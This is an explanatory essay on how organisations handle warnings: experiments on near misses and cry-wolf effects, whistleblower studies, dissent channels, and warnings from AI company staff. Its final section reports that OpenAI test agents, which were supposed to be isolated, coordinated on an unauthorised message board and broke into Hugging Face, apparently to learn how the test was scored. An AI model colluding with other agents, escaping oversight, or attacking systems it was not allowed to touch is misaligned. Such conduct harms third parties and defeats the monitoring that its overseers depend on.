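Professionals did no better than students in a Dutch version of the task. In *Quality of group decisions by board members*, Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021) put 141 paid board members of non-profit organisations into groups of three and asked them to choose a manager. Only eight of the 42 groups that reached a decision (19%) picked the best candidate. Yet all eight board members who had seen the complete information beforehand had picked that candidate on their own. When most members of a group started with the same favourite, the group chose that person 83% of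 the time. The groups were fairly confident in their decisions, but more confident groups were no more likely to be right.

The task was harder than most board meetings. Participants handed back their papers before the discussion and had 15 minutes to decide, and nobody told them that their information differed. A board might do better if it circulated the original documents, or asked each person what they know before asking what they prefer, but the experiment did not test either change.

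### Luck mistaken for skill

People may read a dangerous event as good news even when everyone can see it. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the manager of an imaginary space mission. The manager made the same decisions in all three versions of the story, including skipping checks because of time pressure. In the first version, the mission succeeded without trouble. In the second, the near miss, a design flaw caused a problem, but the position of the sun happened to save the mission. In the third, the same flaw destroyed the spacecraft. Participants rated the manager about the same after the near miss as after the untroubled success, but differently after the loss of the spacecraft.

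Dillon and Tinsley also had people decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a likely sandstorm, in an experiment they described with Peter Madsen in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2011. A severe storm had a 40% chance of wrecking a wheel. Some participants also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About three-quarters of them drove on, compared with 13% of the others.

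Survival is sometimes evidence of safety. If someone thinks the risk of failure is equally likely to be 5% or 40%, three safe trips should lower their probability that it is 40% from 50% to about 20%. This applies less to the rover's drivers, because they already had a figure for the risk. And if a trip ends safely but leaves damage, as several shuttle flights did, the damage may be a reason to raise the estimate. Dillon and Tinsley found that near misses made people feel safer without necessarily lowering their stated probability of failure. A manager might therefore quote the same odds as last year and still take more risk.

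*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) studied decisions about hurricanes, cruises and deep-water drilling. People became more willing to take risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, but more cautious when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. In later experiments, short reminders about accountability, the importance of the project and the need to avoid risk made business students and NASA managers more critical of near misses.

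Airline records fit this pattern. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley reported in 2016 that US airlines' safety improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those in which it was less apparent. They analyzed records from 1990 to 2007, so other changes at the airlines may explain part of the improvement. In 2023, Aiyer and colleagues directly replicated a classic 1988 experiment on the more general tendency to judge a decision by its result. They again found that people rated the same medical decision as worse when it turned out badly.

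### How far a listener moves

In 2000, Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger published experiments on how people use advice. Participants answered factual questions, saw an adviser's answer and then gave a final answer, which was generally closer to their own first answer than to the adviser's. Yaniv and Kleinberger's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own view but can see only the adviser's conclusion. They also found that an adviser could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

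Many researchers have since repeated this design. Bailey and colleagues combined 129 datasets in 2022 and found that people moved, on average, 39% of the way towards the advice. At that rate, an executive who estimates that a leak will cost $10 million and hears $20 million from someone equally well informed would settle on about $14 million. A plain average would give $15 million, so the bias is mild for a single piece of advice.

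Soll and Larrick showed in 2009 that people often either split the difference with an adviser or ignore the adviser altogether, a pattern that the average hides. A listener who ignores one warning in three gives those warnings no weight, which is more serious than slightly discounting every warning. When the adviser knows much more than the listener, as an engineer who has examined the damaged part usually does, even splitting the difference is too little, and the listener should move most of the way to the adviser's view.

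A manager's insecurity can make this worse. Fast, Burris and Bartel (2014) put participants in the role of a manager and led some of them to doubt their competence. These participants asked for less input, thought worse of an employee who spoke up and were less willing to adopt the employee's suggestion. Defensiveness accounted for the effect. In the same paper's survey of real managers, those who felt less capable also asked for fewer opinions and heard fewer.

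This result suggests that a memo criticising a manager's past decisions threatens the person whose help the writer needs. The writer could instead present the same facts as new test results that the manager could not have known about. But Fast and his colleagues manipulated the manager's confidence, not the wording of the message, so this advice is an inference from their findings. The employee in their experiment was also proposing an improvement, and a warning of disaster might frighten an insecure manager into listening or make them even more defensive.

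### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

Organisations that worry about too much agreement sometimes appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured option. In two papers in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared devil's advocates with sincere dissenters. In one experiment, people discussing a personal injury case responded to a devil's advocate by producing more thoughts in support of their original view. In the other, a sincere dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of three kinds of devil's advocate, including one known to hold the view they had been told to defend. People seem to try harder to explain a disagreement when it isn't a performance.

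Nemeth measured the thoughts and solutions people produced, not whether a group reached a correct decision. Devil's advocates have a better record on correct decisions. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but they also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. Coffeng and colleagues note that a positive result for a similar technique came from only 25 groups. They also cite a 2015 review that found no robust benefit from devil's advocates, structured discussion or training when the important facts are divided among members.

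Their own trial showed no benefit from using a procedure. In half of the groups, members either each argued for one candidate or filled in a chart of strengths and weaknesses. Three of these 21 groups chose the best candidate, compared with five of the 21 that used no procedure, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But groups using a procedure were more convinced that they had weighed the pros and cons properly, so a company that adopted one might become more confident in its decisions without making better ones.

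The findings may differ because the groups lacked different things. A devil's advocate can make people examine an argument nobody has bothered to make, but cannot supply a fact the advocate does not know. In Israel in 2023, the evidence came from the Unit 8200 analyst, not from the unit assigned to challenge accepted premises.

### After false alarms

The cry-wolf effect occurs when people respond less to warnings after earlier ones prove false. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested it with students who had to decide, over a long series of imaginary nights, whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, and leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night brought a large penalty. A computer forecast the temperature and advised them when to salt. The researchers varied how often the advice was a false alarm.

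Students made worse decisions when the false-alarm rate was very high, as the fable predicts. They also did worse when it was very low, presumably because the computer then missed more freezing nights. Lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing improved the students' decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice. That supports the theoretical argument for giving listeners a probability, though these students had many nights to learn what the numbers meant.

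Simmons and Sutter (2009) provide a check with real casualties, from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. They compared areas by their false-alarm ratio, the share of tornado warnings that no tornado followed. After allowing for other differences, they found more deaths and injuries where the ratio was higher. An increase of one standard deviation, a typical difference between areas, went with 12% to 29% more deaths. The benefit of earlier warnings was about the same size, so forecasters could not expect to save lives by accepting more false alarms to miss fewer tornadoes, or the reverse.

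Surveys that asked people what they did have produced conflicting results. Trainor and colleagues found in 2015 that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter. Lim and colleagues found no such relationship in 2019, in four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. In both studies, people's impressions of the local false-alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest explanation of the deaths, that residents keep count of false alarms and lose trust. Residents may respond to their experience of false alarms without being able to report the rate accurately, or the areas may differ in some way that the casualty analysis missed.

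These studies make a moderate cry-wolf effect likely, though much weaker than in the fable. It is less clear how they apply to an insider who gives one serious warning in a career. Tornado warnings come from one national service about one kind of event, while a company's executives may hear about different dangers from different people. None of these experiments shows whether one engineer's false alarm would make executives less likely to believe the next engineer.

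### Messages about AI

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines about AI that stressed either catastrophic risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it but not less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern. This is evidence against the common criticism that warnings about catastrophe distract the public from harms already happening.

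So a warning can change what members of the public say they fear, at least shortly after they read it. The experiment does not show whether the messenger matters as much as in the war warnings that Meyer and his colleagues studied. Researchers could test this by showing officials the same AI safety memo and randomly varying whether its author is a current employee, a former employee who gave up shares, a university scientist or a rival company. They could also vary whether the officials can have the evidence checked. Such experiments seem to be scarce. Asking officials to commit part of a real budget would reveal more than asking how concerned they felt.

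### From students to executives

Experience does not reliably remove these errors. The Dutch board members did about as badly as students, and NASA staff overlooked the luck in a near miss. In 2018, Sheffer and colleagues reported that serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel were at least as prone as other citizens to several common errors in decision tasks. For example, the politicians were more inclined than other citizens to continue a failing policy because they had already spent money on it.

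Larger stakes may not help much either. In an experiment with 1,236 students in Nairobi, Enke and colleagues (2023) offered some of them more than a month's income for correct answers to problems that usually mislead people, including one about base rates. These students took 40% longer than those offered smaller payments or none, but their answers were only slightly better, if at all. The problems were short, and each student worked alone. An executive facing a large loss can hire experts, order a test or wait before deciding, so the experiment is better evidence about unaided judgement than about what a well-run company could do.

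Executives also have more power than students. See and colleagues found in 2011 that people with more power were more confident and took less advice, which made their answers less accurate. If that holds in companies, student experiments may underestimate how often senior people dismiss a warning. But executives often know things their employees do not, and some of what looks like arrogance may be justified disagreement.

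Laboratory experiments on speaking up leave out some workplace conditions that discourage reporting and others that encourage it. The Dutch students risked no job, income or friendships by reporting the experimenter, which should have made it easier than reporting an employer. But they had only minutes to decide, no colleague to consult and little reason to care about the outcome. In surveys cited by Fischer and Gollwitzer, 26% of workers at a US military base who had seen wrongdoing said they had reported it, as did 47% of those who had seen wrongdoing in a larger survey of government employees. Both figures are well above the 9% in the Dutch laboratory, though they rely on people's own accounts.

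## Workplace surveys and the record of dissent channels

Unlike students in a laboratory, employees usually have to keep working with the person they would be warning. Researchers have used interviews, surveys and company records to study how this affects warnings. These sources describe real jobs but depend on memory and on who agrees to take part.

### Why employees keep quiet

Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, argued that silence is often a feature of a whole organisation, not just its more timid members. Employees discuss what they have seen and come to share the view that speaking up is unwise. If so, a new manager who sincerely wants bad news may still not get any.

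After that theory paper, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees in finance, consulting and other industries for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*. Thirty-four of them (85%) had at least once felt unable to tell a boss about an issue they thought was important. The most common subject was poor performance by a colleague or superior (37.5%), followed by problems with how the organisation worked (35%). The reason employees gave most often for staying silent was that others would see them as complainers or troublemakers and that they would lose relationships they needed.

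The 85% figure counts anyone who had kept quiet even once, including people who had raised dozens of other concerns, and the interviewees volunteered from part-time business classes. The share of problems that people report is a better guide to how many warnings are withheld. Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025), which draws on 1.2 million responses from employees of 98 companies, found that half of those who witness misconduct don't report it.

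Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, used interviews at a large corporation and then surveys to identify five beliefs that employees take for granted. These are that criticising a procedure will offend the boss who designed it, that you need solid data or a solution before you speak, that you shouldn't go over your boss's head, that you shouldn't embarrass your boss in front of others, and that speaking up will hurt your career. The beliefs helped predict who kept quiet even after allowing for other influences. According to Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, people who are reluctant to speak sometimes feel less afraid than out of place. A promise not to punish anyone does little for an employee who thinks that raising a problem is bad manners. Rodney Rocha followed the rule against going over a superior's head when he left his email about Columbia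 unsent.

The belief about careers has some basis. *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) compared people who challenge the way things are done with people who speak up to defend it, in three studies summarised in the Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication*. In data from 281 restaurants, those who challenged more tended to get worse performance ratings. That might only mean that weak performers complain more, so Burris also had 45 business students and professionals play the manager and read about an employee who either challenged or supported a policy. They rated the challenger as less loyal, more threatening and worse at the job, and were less willing to adopt the idea. An experiment with 51 teams of four undergraduates gave similar results. A warning almost always challenges something, so the person giving it starts at a disadvantage.

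Employees who have strong relationships with their leaders may not raise more objections, and their leaders may not accept more of them. The University of Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee manager relationships* describes research in which the investigators expected both effects and found neither.

Morrison later reviewed 158 papers published between 2014 and 2021. Psych Safety's *Employee Voice and Silence*, a summary of that review, highlights the finding that silence is more than the absence of voice. How much people say depends mostly on whether they expect to make a difference, while how much they hold back depends mostly on whether they feel safe. A manager who visibly acts on suggestions could therefore receive many of them and still not hear the worst news if employees feel unsafe. Formal channels can have a similar effect. In one study, employees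 with more access to suggestion boxes and similar channels used them for helpful ideas but became more selective about raising anything that might disturb the group's harmony.

Morrison's review also found a large gap in the standard questionnaires, which cover suggestions for improvement but not fraud, harassment or other misconduct. Most of this research is therefore about people who want to change a procedure, and it may not apply to someone who thinks the procedure will kill people.

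### What happens to people who warn

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied 30 cases of people who did report serious wrongdoing. They chose the cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American whistleblower support group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Fraud (23%) and safety violations (20%) were the most common kinds of wrongdoing. They spent 1.5 to 3 hours on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work. When they could not establish a fact in some cases, they gave a range. For example, 57–67% means 57% of cases certainly fit the description and another 10% might.

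The typical whistleblower was about 45, well educated, and a mid-level employee or executive in an organisation of more than 10,000 people. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Half of the 30 whistleblowers reported first to someone outside the organisation, and at least 83% had done so by their last report.

Retaliation followed in 57–67% of cases. It included harassment (27–37%), unjust dismissal (20–30%) and death threats (13–23%). Whistleblowing damaged the person's career in 43–57% of cases and helped it in 17–30%. Four people (13%) sought anonymity, and two of them lost it.

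At least 87% of these whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive. Money also played a part in 27% of cases and a grudge in at least 33%. All of them turned out to have something to report, so a listener who dismissed everyone with a grudge would have missed at least a third of them. They had overcome obstacles including fear of retaliation (43–83%) and doubt that anyone would act on a report (40–83%). These ranges are wide because sources rarely mention what nearly stopped someone.

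Beri and Baker point out that their sample contains only famous cases in which the report succeeded. It leaves out people whose warnings achieved nothing, people who kept quiet, and people whose employers thanked them and fixed the problem. The retaliation figure could be too high, because punishing a whistleblower can make a case famous, or too low, because people who warned without success may have suffered retaliation that nobody heard about. With 30 cases, chance alone could also shift a figure of 60% by nearly 18 percentage points in either direction.

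*Clean as a whistle* (Brown, 2019) reports an employee survey of 17,778 people in 46 public and private organisations in Australia and New Zealand. Of these, 7,326 had seen wrongdoing and 5,055 had reported it. Griffith University's *World's largest whistleblowing project throws weight behind reforms* (2019) gives figures from the same project on where they reported it.

| | 30 famous cases | Broad survey |
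|---|---|---|
| Suffered for reporting | 57–67% faced retaliation | 42% said managers or colleagues treated them badly |
| Went outside first | 50% | About 1% went directly to a regulator or similar body |
| Went outside eventually | At least 83% | About 16% went to such a body; under 1% went to the media |

The way cases become famous could explain the gap in the last row. Outside reports make up 16% of workplace cases, but they would make up 83% of a list of notable whistleblowers if they were 26 times as likely as internal reports to end up on it. That multiple isn't implausible, because hardly anyone hears about a problem that a company fixes privately. People who picture a whistleblower as someone who goes to the press are thinking of a very small minority.

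The two measures of suffering differ, because someone can feel badly treated without anyone having retaliated. In the survey, 82% of those who reported wrongdoing said they experienced at least one informal consequence, such as stress or isolation, and 49% said they experienced at least one formal one, such as a poor appraisal, a missed promotion or dismissal. Managers and compliance staff who described cases they knew about also said the person was treated badly in 34% of them.

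The seniority of the accused was the strongest predictor of bad treatment by management. On a five-point scale, where 3 is neither good nor bad, people who reported ordinary colleagues rated their treatment by management at 3.3 on average, and those who reported senior managers rated it at 2.2. Nearly half of all reports mixed a matter of public interest with a personal grievance. These also went badly, and managers may have been tempted to treat the whole complaint as a personal dispute. A busy executive might have read Roger Boisjoly's July 1985 memo the same way, because it warned of a fatal seal failure and also complained about how little support his team had.

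Many reports led to action. Of the ordinary employees who reported something, 37% said their organisation found wrongdoing and dealt with at least part of it. Managers and compliance staff said the same of 56% of the cases they described. Such successes rarely appear in books about ignored warnings.

Brown says the sample was probably not representative, because most of the organisations that joined already took an interest in whistleblowing. Conditions elsewhere may be worse. Jaclyn Jaeger reports that in both the 2020 and 2023 Global Business Ethics Surveys, 46% of those who had reported misconduct said they experienced retaliation. Queensland's Crime and Corruption Commission (2007) reported that in an earlier survey of Australian public servants, only 22% of whistleblowers said they were treated badly. The later survey included private companies and many personal grievances, so the two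 results do not show that treatment got worse.

Formal protection often meant little in practice. All 36 organisations that answered the question said they assessed the risk of reprisals after a report, but only 8% of the people who had reported knew of any such assessment. Those whose employer immediately assessed the risk rated their treatment by management at 3.8, compared with 2.5 where there was no assessment. Employers that assess the risk are probably better in other ways too, so the assessment itself may explain only part of the difference. Griffith University's *Most deserving whistleblowers get no protection new research shows* (2021) reports an analysis of more than 1,300 cases, in which over half of the public-interest whistleblowers who suffered serious repercussions received no remedy.

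### Whether reports help the organisation

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, found that companies that received more reports through their internal hotlines later faced fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. They studied nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies, using data from NAVEX Global, which runs such hotlines. Their finding suggests that a rising number of complaints is not in itself a sign that a company is in trouble, though managers may take it as one.

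The published abstract doesn't give the size of the effect, but Stubben and Welch shared some figures from an earlier draft in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). A company with hotline use one standard deviation higher than another's had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. Its employees were no more likely to report to regulators.

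The likely explanation is that reports let managers fix problems before they become expensive. Good managers may also both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits, in which case the hotline might add nothing. Companies that used their hotlines heavily were older and more profitable, and those with weaker corporate governance used them less. Stubben and Welch controlled for the differences they could measure, but some differences in how well companies are run can't be measured. One bias runs the other way, because a company with more wrongdoing should have both more reports and more lawsuits. Companies with more reports had fewer lawsuits despite this bias, which makes the result more convincing. A company could test whether hotlines help by advertising its own in randomly chosen branches and comparing what happened there with what happened in the others.

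Most hotline reports were about everyday problems. About 55% concerned harassment, discrimination and other personnel matters, 8% workplace safety and 0.7% accounting. Stubben and Welch could not read the text of the reports, so they could not tell how many warned of a major danger or what happened to the ones that did.

### Channels for dissent

A hotline only delivers a message, while some channels also require the recipient to do something with it. Five well-known channels differ considerably in what they require.

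| Channel | What the recipient must do | Power to stop an action |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation's confidential incident reports | Analyse them and pass on hazards | None |
| Israeli Military Intelligence's devil's-advocate unit | Nothing; senior officials receive its papers | None |
| State Department Dissent Channel | Reply on the substance | None |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission's differing professional opinions | Convene a panel, decide in writing, hear an appeal | Only if the deciding official agrees |
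| SEC and CFTC reward programmes | Assess the tip | Yes, through law enforcement |

Aviation's confidential reporting system grew out of a near miss that too few people heard about. In autumn 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood a clearance to land and narrowly missed a mountain. United told its own pilots but had no regular way to tell other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake, and all 92 people on board died. Since 1976 pilots, controllers and others have been able to send confidential reports to the space agency NASA, which removes the names before sharing them. NASA can't punish anyone, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can, waives the penalty for most unintentional violations if the person reports them within ten days. People have sent in more than two million reports, which suggests that many are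 willing to speak up under these terms.

Getting someone to act on warnings is harder than collecting them. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. That March, the National Transportation Safety Board published findings from voluntary safety reports and FAA data. At least once a month from 2011 to 2024, airline pilots near the airport received an automated instruction to avoid a helicopter. From late 2021 to the end of 2024, helicopters and airliners passed within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically 85 times. The FAA closed the stretch of helicopter route near the runway only after the collision. The warnings were on file, but no rule set the number of near misses that would require a review.

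Israel set up its devil's-advocate unit after the surprise attack of 1973. Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of research in Military Intelligence, described it in the Brookings Institution paper *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007). Experienced officers criticise other departments' assessments and write papers arguing the opposite, which go to the head of Military Intelligence and the main decision-makers. Individual analysts can also circulate memos that disagree with their superiors. Most of these papers are secret, so outsiders cannot count how often they were right or changed anything. The one public test came in 2023, when the unit did not prevent leaders from holding on to a mistaken belief about Hamas.

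If the staff of such a unit write an opposing paper whether or not an attack is coming, then by Bayes' rule their disagreement alone does not change the odds of an attack, and a reader might ignore it. Only new evidence or a better argument in the paper should change the reader's mind. Experiments have also found that people respond better to sincere dissenters than to appointed ones.

The State Department's dissent channel is for sincere dissenters. In 1970 about 250 of the department's employees signed a letter against the invasion of Cambodia, and President Richard Nixon called a senior official at night and demanded that he fire them. They kept their jobs, but The Foreign Service Journal (2023) describes intense pressure to silence them. The department recognised a right to dissent in February 1971 and issued instructions that November. The head of an internal discussion group objected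 that the instructions did not require anyone to act on a dissent, according to *The State Department Dissent Channel*, a history from AFSA, the diplomats' professional association. In April 1972 the department made its policy planning staff responsible for dealing with dissents.

Under the rules in the U.S. Department of State's *Dissent Channel* (1998), employees can expect "serious, high-level review and response". The planning staff have two working days to acknowledge a message and 30 to 60 to reply on the substance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"*. The department doesn't publish the messages. The Foreign Service Journal says that recent dissents have led to new policies, but there is no public tally of how many did or how many received only a reply.

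In one dissent channel message that became public, 23 diplomats at the embassy in Kabul warned on 13 July 2021 that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left, and urged a faster evacuation. Kabul fell on 15 August, before the withdrawal was complete. Secretary of State Antony Blinken later told Congress that he had read the message and replied, that it had not predicted a collapse before the troops left, and that some of what it proposed was already under way. The channel therefore got the warning to the head of the department and produced a reply within weeks. It is hard to establish whether the warning sped up the evacuation, because the department was already planning flights for Afghans who had worked for the United States.

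Superiors have a duty to reply to a dissent, but they can still resent it. When about 1,000 State Department employees signed a dissent against President Trump's travel ban in January 2017, the White House press secretary said they should either "get with the program or they can go". The department also has fewer senior diplomats to sign or answer dissents. CBS News' *Shrinking of diplomatic ranks has weakened U.S. overseas influence, report says* (2026) reports 725 in October 2026, down from about 1,200 in January 2025.

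The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, has a more demanding procedure. An employee who disagrees with an established position can file a differing professional opinion. Three people review it, one of them chosen from a list the employee proposes, and a senior official then makes a written decision, which the employee can appeal. A separate procedure covers staff who refuse to sign off on a document, and managers must answer the objection before issuing the document.

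Michael Peck used the first procedure in 2013. He had been the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, and argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that it could withstand stronger shaking from nearby faults. The panel disagreed, and in 2014 the agency's top staff official rejected his appeal. The panel may have been right, so Peck's loss doesn't prove that the channel failed. He got a reasoned answer from people who had studied the question, which the TEPCO team didn't get when Sakae Muto set aside its tsunami estimate. But the NRC appointed the panel, decided the case and heard the appeal, so a critic who distrusted the agency would have little reason to accept the result.

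The SEC and CFTC reward programmes, which date from the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, give outsiders a reason to investigate. A person whose original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. False tips earn nothing, so people have little financial reason to submit them, though the rule can't prevent them. Beri and Baker report that the SEC programme had recovered more than $4 billion in penalties by 2023.

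In the 2024 fiscal year the SEC received about 24,980 tips and rewarded 47 people. Those numbers don't give a success rate, because awards come years after the tips and, according to the agency's annual report, two individuals sent more than 14,000 of that year's tips. The figures show how much noise a popular channel attracts. Critics cited by Beri and Baker estimate that 30 to 50 staff sift the tips, or about 500 to 830 tips each for the year.

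Staff also have to understand the warnings they receive. Harry Markopolos, one of the 30 whistleblowers, sent the SEC analyses of Bernard Madoff's fund several times from 2000 onwards, before the reward programme existed. SEC staff investigated Madoff more than once but missed the fraud, which came out only when Madoff confessed in December 2008. A reward might have encouraged more people like Markopolos to come forward, but it would not have helped the examiners follow his mathematics.

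The SEC and CFTC can go to court to stop a fraud, but only if someone appears to be breaking the laws they enforce. An engineer who thought a lawful product was dangerous would have no violation to report. The agencies' rewards for whistleblowers may also draw people away from internal channels. Stubben and Welch found that accounting complaints became a smaller share of hotline reports after 2010. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act's own protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC, which gives employees another reason to go to the SEC early.

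Few organisations let a dissenter stop an action outright. Toyota does on its assembly lines, where any worker can pull a cord to call for help, and the line halts if nobody fixes the problem in time. Airline captains can refuse to take off. In both cases a pause usually does little harm, so even a fairly high rate of false alarms is tolerable. Shutting down a nuclear plant can cost more than a million dollars a day, which gave the NRC a reason to make Peck argue his case first. Delaying Challenger until a warm afternoon would have done little harm, and Thiokol had something close to a veto, since George Hardy had said he would not launch over its objection, but that veto belonged to Thiokol's managers rather than the engineers who wanted to use it.

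## Warnings from staff of AI companies

Employees of frontier labs have emailed their superiors, signed open letters, talked to reporters anonymously and resigned in public. Few of them could stop a test or a launch, and most of their evidence stays inside the companies. But outsiders can compare at least one warning with what happened next. Two employees complained about how OpenAI monitored tests of AI agents, and months later, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems.

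### The departures of 2024

Several safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024. Jan Leike, who helped lead its research on controlling future systems, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted by the blogger paddo in *I Agree With Jacob*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. His willingness to lose that much money is evidence that he was sincere. OpenAI later said it would not take back shares that former employees had already earned.

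In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter, "A Right to Warn". The Hill reported that six of them stayed anonymous. The signatories asked the companies to drop agreements that barred criticism about risks, to promise not to retaliate, and to support an anonymous way to raise concerns with regulators and the public. They wrote that confidentiality terms kept them from speaking "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". According to the New York Post (2024), OpenAI replied that it had a proven record of holding products back until the necessary safeguards were in place.

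The signers were asking for permission to give details, so readers had few details to judge. The letter was mostly about the freedom to warn, and it left open how serious the dangers were.

### Two emails before a break-in

Two OpenAI employees told top executives by email that they worried the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures. New York Times reporters saw the messages, and Business Standard carried their account in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

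In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

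OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. He added that it had slowed some of its research and needed to improve faster, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times report.

The emails are better evidence than most warnings about AI. The two employees had access to the facts, wrote before the event and named a fault that executives could check by looking at what the monitors covered. They also wrote in private, so nobody can dismiss the emails as publicity. But reporters, like the inquiries into earlier disasters, had reason to look for such messages only after the event. The published account doesn't establish that the employees expected a break-in or that closer monitoring would have prevented one, although it seems a monitor could catch hundreds of agents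 planning an attack in writing.

Other OpenAI staff had complained about security since before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Five people told Reuters that these staff took their concerns to top leaders and the board (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, AsiaOne, 2026). One complaint was that anybody with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Some staff concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and holds much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls.

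In October federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Former employees told Reuters they were not surprised. The arrest supports their general view of OpenAI's security more than their specific complaint about access to code, because restricting that access would not have kept a recorder out of a meeting room.

People also disagree about what the break-in proved. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, blamed OpenAI's management and objected to the term "rogue agents", arguing that the agents "actually do what they are programmed to do" (Marcus, 2026, *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*). Kokotajlo told the Times that OpenAI had both poor security and careless training that inclined its models towards such behaviour, and that other companies were not much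 better. The two accounts overlap, because OpenAI had trained the agents, set the test and chosen how closely to watch it, even though nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. On either account, the two employees were right about what they had asked executives to fix.

### A letter that the bosses signed

On 28 July, after the break-in, employees of the leading labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automating AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that countries would need to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

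An open letter asking Washington for a way to slow AI had 1,134 signers on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. By early August the programmer Simon Willison was citing 1,324. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A day after the letter was published, thezvi reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it as companies.

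Engineers at Thiokol had to persuade their managers, but some of the most powerful people at the AI labs were among those giving this warning, so disbelief at the top was not the main obstacle. The request was also mild. Fortune (2026) described it as a request for tools to slow down AI "if it ever becomes necessary", so a company could support it without delaying anything right away.

Many of the letter's more than 1,300 signers probably relied on the same internal results and conversations, so their signatures are weaker evidence for its claims than the same number of independent judgments would be. The letter is stronger evidence of what staff believe. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. Common knowledge is something everyone knows and knows that the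 others know too. It can make further warnings easier, since people in the Palermo experiment objected far more readily with others than alone.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) reproduces some of his posts. Zeteo reported that he later told CNN he was less frightened by today's models than by the prospect of AI making itself more intelligent, which made his a strategic warning about where development was heading.

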